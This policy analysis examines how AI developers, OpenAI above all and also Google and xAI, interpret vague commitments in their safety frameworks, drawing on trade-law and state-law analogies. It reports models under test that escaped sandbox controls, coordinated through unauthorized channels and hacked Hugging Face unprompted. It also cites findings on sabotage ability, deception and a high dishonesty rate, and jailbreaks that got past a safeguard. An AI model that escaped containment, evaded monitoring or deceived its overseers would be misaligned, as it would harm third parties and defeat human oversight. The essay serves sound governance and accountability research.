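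Russia passed every test. The UN General Assembly had recognized that the situation with Ukraine involved armed conflict, so the panel readily found an emergency. Russia had described the emergency largely through a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border, but the panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were an immediate response to a trade agreement between Ukraine and the European Union, but treated this as only part of the explanation because Ukraine's choice of trading partner was connected to the wider conflict. An economic analysis of the case, *Separating the Political from the Economic*, found obvious commercial motives for the restrictions and questioned whether Russia had acted in good faith. It left open whether a panel would demand more in a dispute less closely connected to war.

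The decision supports the third view only in part. An outside panel took one judgment away from Russia and placed light limits on others, even though Russia considered the clause entirely its own to apply. But the panel could do this because the drafters had listed circumstances that an outsider could check. If Article XXI had contained only the words "which it considers necessary", the panel would have had much less to review.

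The panel also noted that most governments had used the emergency clause for armed conflicts and acute crises, and had seldom used it to disguise protectionism. They showed this restraint even though they largely judged their own cases. Governments may have held back because abusing the exception invites others to do the same to their exporters, but the public has no comparable way to retaliate against an AI developer.

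### The American attempt to end review

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States has since asked WTO members to overrule the panel's reading by adopting an "authoritative interpretation" of Article XXI. Under the proposal, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether a war or emergency existed. A panel would only "note the invocation", according to the passage reproduced in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The United States argues that litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires.

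In testimony to Congress, Shaw (2026) described the American position as reasserting that the exception was always meant to be self-judging. The treaty's drafting history partly supports both sides. In 1947 an American delegate said that members would determine their own security interests, and that nobody could claim that a measure within the exception violated the rules. But the delegate also warned against an exception so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security", and said that a country harmed by a security measure could still seek redress.

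The Biden administration's December 2024 version of the proposal kept that last idea. A country hurt by a security measure could ask for its trade concessions to be rebalanced without any panel judging whether the measure was justified. It is unclear whether the Trump administration accepts this. The same approach could work for AI commitments. A developer might remain free to decide that a safeguard was not "appropriate", but deciding so would automatically oblige it to publish its reasons or pay for an outside assessment. This would place a burden on using the escape clause, as Rosendorff and Milner recommend, without requiring anyone to settle what "appropriate" means.

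The American proposal seems to have made little progress. In May, Barloon (2026) expressed disappointment in *WTO General Council Meeting* that members "could not deliver on key outcomes" at their ministerial conference. If members adopted the proposal, a government's obligations would change considerably even though the text of Article XXI would stay the same.

### What a court could review under SB 53

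California's law gives an outside interpreter a larger role. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. It also prohibits developers of any size from making such statements about catastrophic risk. But neither ban applies to a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this exemption among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

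The exemption requires both good faith, which depends on what the developer actually believed, and reasonableness, which depends on whether it had adequate grounds for that belief. The law has no equivalent of "which it considers", so a court can decide for itself whether a developer meets each condition.

Suppose a framework requires extra monitoring "where appropriate". A developer releases a model without that monitoring and announces that it has followed the framework. If emails show that executives had already concluded that monitoring was appropriate, they did not make the statement in good faith. If they sincerely believed otherwise but ignored alarming test results, the statement may have been honest but unreasonable. If the evidence was mixed and they weighed it carefully, the exemption would probably protect them.

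The state could still seek a penalty for the missing monitoring, because the exemption covers statements, not failures to comply. But the law doesn't specify how a judge should read a company's framework. A judge might look for the best reading, or might accept any reasonable reading by the company that wrote it. Under the second approach, a reasonable reading would protect the developer's conduct as well as its statements. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the first, stricter approach, although that rule applies to the act's own words rather than a company's.

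A developer also benefits from drafting its promises vaguely, because more statements about an unclear promise will seem reasonable. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, and OpenAI answered that its own framework was ambiguous. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model (Fortune, 2026). A court that agreed would give developers a reason to write more precisely, while one that treated the ambiguity as part of "the circumstances" would reward them for leaving it in.

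A court would have more evidence than the public does. Companies may redact their published documents but must keep the originals for five years, and staff who manage the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general. The attorney general can also demand evidence, and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation included an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to toughen the law it had earlier opposed.

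In November, the California attorney general sued OpenAI. The attorney general's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. These are allegations, and the case is only weeks old. Even so, the suit may force OpenAI to defend its decisions before someone it did not choose. But the suit followed a conspicuous incident, and a quiet decision that some assessment wasn't "appropriate" is much less likely to attract a subpoena.

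### Auditors and standard-setters

Independent auditors could routinely examine such quiet decisions. Gallagher reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has begun building the means to do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a detailed proposal, calls for auditors to have deep and timely access to a company's information and sets out several levels of assurance. It also discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor.

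Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill in July 2026 that requires independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first such requirement in any state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

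New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the requirement was removed after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires outside evaluation but has its own escape clauses. CSIS explains that a company can forgo an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find adequate experts.

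Audits make violations easier to detect, but auditors may find little to object to if a company has promised little. If a framework says only that a company will "consider" a safeguard, the minutes of a meeting at which staff considered and rejected it would show compliance. Gallagher expects an audit of Anthropic against its SB 53 document to end the same way. The same objection applies to the Illinois law, whose audits test whether developers follow frameworks they still write themselves.

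The objection is weaker if auditors publish their reasoning. Reports explaining why one company's monitoring was "appropriate" and another's was not could gradually give the word a shared meaning, as court decisions do for a legal standard. But redactions could prevent this, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept the client's interpretation.

Some reformers would therefore take the writing of standards away from developers too. The accounting rules that Gallagher offers as a model come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system for AI in which the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving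 them.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed duties | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | The developer | The developer |
| SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general and the courts |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | An auditor hired by the developer |
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, overseen by the government |
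| US company accounts | The Financial Accounting Standards Board | Outside auditors, overseen by a federal regulator |

The accounting comparison assumes that experts already know roughly what good practice looks like. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opponent of prescriptive rules, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but disagrees that the regulated companies should. Developers allowed to choose among competing private regulators might also choose the most lenient, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licenses. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for frameworks or independent verification.

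### Questions of fact that divide the three views

The three views lead to different expectations about how companies and governments act when a commitment becomes burdensome. Critics expect a developer to interpret its wording more loosely as compliance becomes more burdensome. Defenders of flexibility expect firm wording to fail under the same pressure, either because the company amends it or because staff become reluctant to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Only cases in which compliance was burdensome can test these expectations.

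It is also uncertain whether outside review gives vague words real content. AI law is too new to offer much evidence, but courts have interpreted words such as "practicable" in other fields for decades. If those courts have regularly required parties to do things the parties had called impracticable, that would support the third view. The Russian case shows that a tribunal can insist on its right to review a decision and then require very little of the party that made it.

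Internal review might achieve the same result as outside review at lower cost. The Pentagon relies on its own senior officials to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", and AI companies have safety committees and boards. The best evidence that such reviewers can replace an outsider would be cases where they blocked something their organization badly wanted and the decision held.

Better drafting might help even where no outsider can enforce a commitment. A numerical threshold lets journalists and employees see a breach, although xAI's defense of its coding model shows that a company can still dispute what the threshold covers. If developers can escape precise clauses this easily, reformers should put most of their effort into securing outside review. But better wording is worth pursuing even before any auditor or court is in place if it makes such excuses embarrassing enough to change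 what companies do.

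## How OpenAI read its own framework when two thresholds were reached

In 2026 two OpenAI models reached cybersecurity thresholds at which the company had promised to take expensive precautions. It made those promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the safety framework it first published in December 2023. Both times, OpenAI had to decide what the same text required.

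The framework tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a model at either threshold, and also while it develops a Critical one.

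OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group can ask for deeper testing, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without them. The board may reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favors a narrow reading of any duty to stop work.

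### GPT-5.3-Codex and the condition of autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model had passed the company's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient to prove High capability. Since it could not rule out that capability, it applied the label as a precaution.

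Most of the duties that follow from the label concern outsiders who might misuse a model, but one concerns misalignment, the possibility that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Three passages in the framework are relevant to that duty.

| Passage | Wording | Is autonomy a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | No |
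| Risks of High cyber capability | Describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Yes, but the passage describes a risk and imposes no duty |
| Response to long-range autonomy | Requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Not in the words, though the row is about autonomy |

Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

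There is a reasonable case for this reading. According to the passage on risks, the safeguards exist because a model might get past the sandbox that confines it or the software that monitors it, and OpenAI could then lose track of other dangers. A model that can't act independently for long seems less likely to manage that. The third passage also appears in a column headed "Potential response". Some other entries in that column describe what OpenAI should do after testers find a troubling ability, so the entry on autonomy might likewise apply only to models that have it.

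But the passage that imposes the safeguards has no such condition, and OpenAI could easily have repeated it there. An appendix also counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists claims that the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". It suggests supporting this claim with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way OpenAI fears. If the requirement never applied to models without autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to include this claim.

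According to the appendix, OpenAI could skip some safeguards on either reading if a model lacked autonomy. The stricter reading required OpenAI to demonstrate this lack of autonomy in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, while OpenAI's own reading required such a report only if it concluded that the model was autonomous.

### A condition without a reliable test

OpenAI could not easily have shown that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this capability and relied on proxies, such as TerminalBench, a test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. According to a company spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these tests, and internal experts, including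 the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI published mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite that measures planning and execution of multi-stage attacks. But in OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of analysis. None of these tests measured autonomy as the framework defines it.

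OpenAI treated the two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It had no evidence of long-range autonomy and assumed that the model lacked it, although it had no reliable way to test for it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber capability, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

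Those safeguards would probably have been burdensome. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but the software reviewed activity only after it had happened. The company conceded that this was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. To satisfy the stricter reading, it would have needed faster monitoring or other convincing evidence, such as proof that the model was well aligned. There was some evidence of alignment, as OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behavior. But Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

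Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity altogether. He wrote that OpenAI was blaming its criteria instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. He probably overstates the case about the text, since the passage on risks gives OpenAI's reading some support. His criticism is more convincing on timing, because the framework had been public for almost ten months and OpenAI announced its interpretation alongside the first model to which the disputed safeguards might apply. OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but outsiders have no evidence of that beyond its own statement.

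When Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the allegation, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has since announced action against OpenAI, but over a different event.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Many copies of it cooperated through channels OpenAI had not authorized, and no person directed the attack.

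OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. In a multistate letter on August 4, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated.

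The incident closely resembled the danger described in the passage OpenAI had relied on in February, that of a model bypassing sandboxing or monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. But the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI misread its framework in February. A different model caused most of the damage, and did so during testing, while the disputed requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI might have fully obeyed the stricter reading and still monitored these tests poorly. The incident does weaken the case for treating a model as non-autonomous until tests show otherwise, because a company without good tests may learn of a model's autonomy only when something goes wrong.

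California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The first page of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, despite having assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control.

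This approach could make the framework's exact wording less important. The state could argue that OpenAI's experiments endangered the public without necessarily establishing what "in conjunction with" modified in a table. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI develops models, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine. The allegation that OpenAI misled people could still bring its published commitments into the case. No court has ruled on OpenAI's February interpretation, and the California attorney general has not announced any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the attorney general said only that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law, alongside its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

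### Whether a model had already reached Critical

The July incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had crossed its higher threshold, Critical, without declaring it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that the company's models had reached that level in cybersecurity. The framework defines Critical in two alternative ways.

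A model meets one definition of the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A single intrusion, however serious, would not establish this. The phrase "all severity levels" makes the threshold especially hard to interpret. Read literally, it would exclude a model that had found only the most dangerous flaws until someone showed that it could find minor ones too. OpenAI more likely meant that the model's abilities must extend to the most severe flaws, but the framework doesn't explain the phrase.

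The other definition, which doesn't contain those words, covers a model that can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The July attack fits this definition better, since the models chose their own target and pursued it for days. Because the framework leaves the relevant words undefined, OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, that the strategy was not new, or that many cooperating copies are not "a model".

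OpenAI kept its lower classification. In August it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. It never publicly classified the research model as Critical, and it says the first model to receive that label was Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

### Astra and the promise to halt development

For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Two later OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), describe what the company stopped and when it resumed. Both discuss reinforcement learning,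 a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Development work |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Cannot rule out Critical | Pauses Astra activities that do not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | May be Critical | Reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; keeps its largest planned run on hold but continues smaller-scale training |
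| August 28 | No new announcement | Restarts a large reinforcement-learning run |
| September 1 | Critical | Declares the safeguards sufficient for release; still holds back some smaller experimental runs |

OpenAI did not announce at any point in this sequence that it had stopped all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But Fortune (2026) said the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. The framework's own verb, "halt", is closer to Fortune's description.

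The starting date of the duty to halt is also uncertain. In February, OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to apply the safeguards for a High model. If the same rule applied to Critical, the duty began on August 7, and OpenAI restarted the large run three weeks later. If only a confirmed finding counted, the duty began on September 1, the day OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release, so the clause would have required no interruption. OpenAI paused some work on August 7, which suggests that it at least partly accepted the earlier date.

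### How OpenAI applied the words of the promise

OpenAI seems to have interpreted "halt" as applying to particular activities rather than to the model as a whole. Work on Astra that met the new security controls could continue, and other work had to wait. The framework gives this reading some support because it requires safeguards for Critical models "during development", which would make little sense if development could never continue. OpenAI also needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and whether its safeguards worked.

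Those reasons justify an exception for testing and safety research more easily than one for other training. But the 2025 clause lacks the exception for "safety-enhancing development" that was in OpenAI's 2023 framework. In August, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved activities into more secure systems, but it did not limit the continuing work to those purposes. Its smaller-scale training served partly to assess model behavior and check the safeguards, so an outsider can't cleanly separate it from development that improved the models' capabilities.

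"Further development" is also ambiguous, since it might cover only the version of Astra that OpenAI had tested, later versions too, or any model likely to be as capable. OpenAI read the phrase fairly broadly, since the large runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. It could have continued those runs by arguing that they would produce different models, so here the company did not choose the reading that suited it best.

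The word "specified" is the most open to argument. For High models, the framework contains a long appendix on security controls, such as strict limits on access to a model, and examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment. It has no equivalent for Critical models. The natural way to specify a Critical standard would have been to add one to the framework. OpenAI instead described new requirements in its August posts, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of every use of Astra with software tools. On August 18 it still described these requirements as something it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks.

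If a description in a blog post or an internal document counts as specifying a standard, OpenAI may have met the condition early, perhaps by August 7. If the standard had to be complete and comparable to the appendix for High models, OpenAI probably had not met it when it restarted the large run. Taken alone, the clause would also let development resume as soon as OpenAI had written down adequate standards, even if it had not yet put them into practice. But other parts of the framework require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI put many controls into practice, but it never published a complete Critical standard that outsiders could compare them against.

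### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

On September 1 OpenAI relied on the phrase "sufficiently minimize" to declare Astra ready for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions.

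These are substantial improvements. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it did not include those thresholds in its September announcement, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 percent was well above the threshold or barely met it.

The company had already accepted known weaknesses in February. Before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, testers found six methods that got past one of its safeguards on every sample request they tried. OpenAI decided these should not prevent the release because it had other protections, including the power to suspend users' accounts. The framework lets OpenAI combine safeguards in this way, so poor results for one safeguard won't necessarily stop a launch.

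OpenAI made the September judgment itself. It had promised in August to let government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test Astra, but under the framework their results could only inform the company's decision. OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the board had reviewed the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which supports this process. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

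### A costly delay with limits set by the company

OpenAI did more in August than a company using vague wording to avoid every expensive duty would have done, so the critics' view does not fully account for its actions. It held back its largest planned training run, suspended many activities involving Astra and rebuilt parts of its research systems. It wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

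It is harder to tell how much of the delay came from the framework. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. In its September post, it placed the two-week pause after the incident and said it had used the time to strengthen its training systems. Neither that post nor the August one gives the pause's start and end dates. If the pause was over by August 7, it can't have been a response to the finding that Astra might be Critical. Yet OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The framework's clearest effects are the suspension of Astra work that fell short of the new controls and the extended monitoring, both of which OpenAI linked to its August 7 finding.

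Public pressure may also have mattered. By August OpenAI had admitted to an attack on another company, and state attorneys general were asking questions. The February decision, in which OpenAI chose the reading that required less of it, attracted much less attention. The wording also differed, as "halt further development" is much firmer than anything in the February passages. Attention and wording may well both have contributed, but two episodes are too few to separate their effects.

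The competition also continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. The major developers had adopted the milder term "pacing", which OpenAI used in the title of its August 18 post. OpenAI did not invoke its marginal-risk clause in those posts.

OpenAI's reading of "halt" is a defensible way to apply an unfinished clause. A complete stop might have interrupted safety testing that the company needed, while the narrower pause covered the activities with the weakest protection. But OpenAI chose the new controls, decided which activities met them and judged when the large run could resume. Even an outsider who accepted its reading could not have checked whether the company applied it consistently.

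### The update that OpenAI expected to make

OpenAI had expected to avoid this problem. In April 2025 it wrote that it had no Critical models and added, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". The duty to halt therefore looks like a temporary measure in case a model reached Critical before OpenAI had written proper standards, which it did not expect to happen. Anthropic had similarly left its higher safety levels largely blank in 2023. Because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, it did not strictly break a commitment when Astra reached Critical before the update. But it lost the chance to settle what the clause meant before it had a valuable model to protect.

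*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI itself promised to "evolve" the document to bring its new safeguards together and reflect the abilities of future models. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a replacement. The Frontier Governance Framework it issued in May is a separate document.

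OpenAI published further safety measures on November 18, for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the time limit doesn't determine when the company must give that order.

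The February ambiguity also remains in the text. OpenAI promised to state the long-range autonomy condition more clearly in future versions, but it has not published one that does. It also has not published a revised definition of "halt" or a Critical standard in the form it uses for High models. If another model reaches Critical before the revision appears, OpenAI will face the same clause again and may well treat its partial pause in August as a precedent.

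## How Google, xAI and Anthropic decided what their thresholds cover

In February 2026, OpenAI avoided one set of safeguards by treating autonomy as a condition of the duty to apply them. Google and xAI have also released models that critics thought their frameworks covered, and have given reasons for not applying the usual rule. A developer that decides a duty doesn't cover a model never has to argue about what "appropriate" or "sufficient" means. Anthropic, by contrast, had to decide when its expectations were strong enough to meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applied to expected as well as observed progress.

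### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force in February 2026, provides for a risk assessment when Google first deploys a new frontier model outside the company. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google says such a change may alter the risks or undermine its earlier reasons for accepting them. It looks for these changes with capability tests, including automated benchmarks, but doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

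On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems in science and engineering. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported that the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that the ARC Prize Foundation had verified the score. Gemini 3 Pro, the model whose safety tests Google described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), had scored 31.1 percent.

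According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

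Google first argued that the model was the same, but later corrected that statement. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the corrected position. Google did not think the increase in capability triggered its framework's requirements, but it had done additional safety testing and would share the results.

The second argument has some merit. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test knowledge of biological weapons or hacking, so a model could improve greatly on it without becoming much more dangerous in those areas. Google also sets the alert thresholds in its safety tests to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, which leaves room for some improvement between assessments. It tries to test models with the kinds of additions that later products will probably use, which might include a mode like Deep Think. Under its framework, the steps of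 an assessment also "do not need to be repeated where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate".

However, the framework's trigger is an increase in performance, and the new assessment is supposed to find out whether the danger has grown too. To skip the assessment on the grounds that the old conclusion still holds, Google would have to know the result in advance. A rise from 31.1 to 84.6 percent on a test that Google chose to advertise also seems clearly "material", even if some of the gain came from the mode rather than the underlying model.

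The additional testing makes it harder to say whether Google broke its promise. If those tests examined everything a full assessment would, Google did what the framework required while denying that it had to. The passage requires an assessment and doesn't mention publishing it, but outsiders had no results to examine at launch. Nathan Calvin, who had also criticized OpenAI's reading of its framework, objected that companies would have "really bad incentives" if those that disclosed risks faced scrutiny while those that did nothing got "a free pass".

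### Google's new condition and the "experimental" label

Two months later, on April 17, Google rewrote the trigger in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A new version of a model now needs a further assessment only if its capabilities have increased materially and Google believes the increase could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks. Google had used that second point to explain the old rule. It is now a separate condition, and the framework's words "we believe" make it partly self-judging, much like "which it considers" in the trade treaty's security exception.

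Under the new text, Google could accept that Deep Think had improved materially and still decide that no further assessment was necessary. Other changes made the framework stricter. Google now promises to check for material changes in capability after rounds of post-training, when developers refine a model's behavior. It also added lower capability levels for some risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favorable commentary, says it is now easier to understand when and how Google reassesses new versions. That is a real improvement, although Google can still decide for itself whether a new version needs further assessment.

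An earlier dispute was about whether a model had been released at all. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental" without publishing a model card. A Google product leader told TechCrunch that the company had not published one because it considered the release experimental, and that it had already done safety testing. The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke Google's Seoul promises to assess models before deployment and to be open about how it was meeting its commitments.

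Calling the model experimental would be a better excuse if Google had given it only to a few testers, since a small trial limits how many people can misuse it. The label doesn't reduce the risk when anyone can use the model. Google's September 2025 framework avoids this problem by applying to a model's "first external deployment", whatever the company calls the release. The April 2026 version adds an exception for low-risk external deployments, such as those to "a small number of trusted testers", if the appropriate governance function at Google accepts the remaining risk. A public release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be very different from this example, although Google decides which deployments are low-risk.

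### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI used a number. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, made it a condition of deployment that a system have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers first record its answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. They then ask separately what it believes and compare the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

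Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model. xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". xAI did not mention the threshold in the card, although Gallagher presents this reasoning as a claim that the threshold didn't apply. xAI argued that the result was harmless, without explaining how the release could comply with a limit that had no exception for coding models. It also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the same tests as on its main model, Grok 4.

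The framework contained a possible escape clause. In the final section, xAI said that for a certain "type of release", the expected benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. As an example, it said it might give trusted defenders a model with risky hacking abilities. xAI could have argued that a coding model was such a release, but in the model card it did not invoke this clause or weigh the benefits against the benchmark result.

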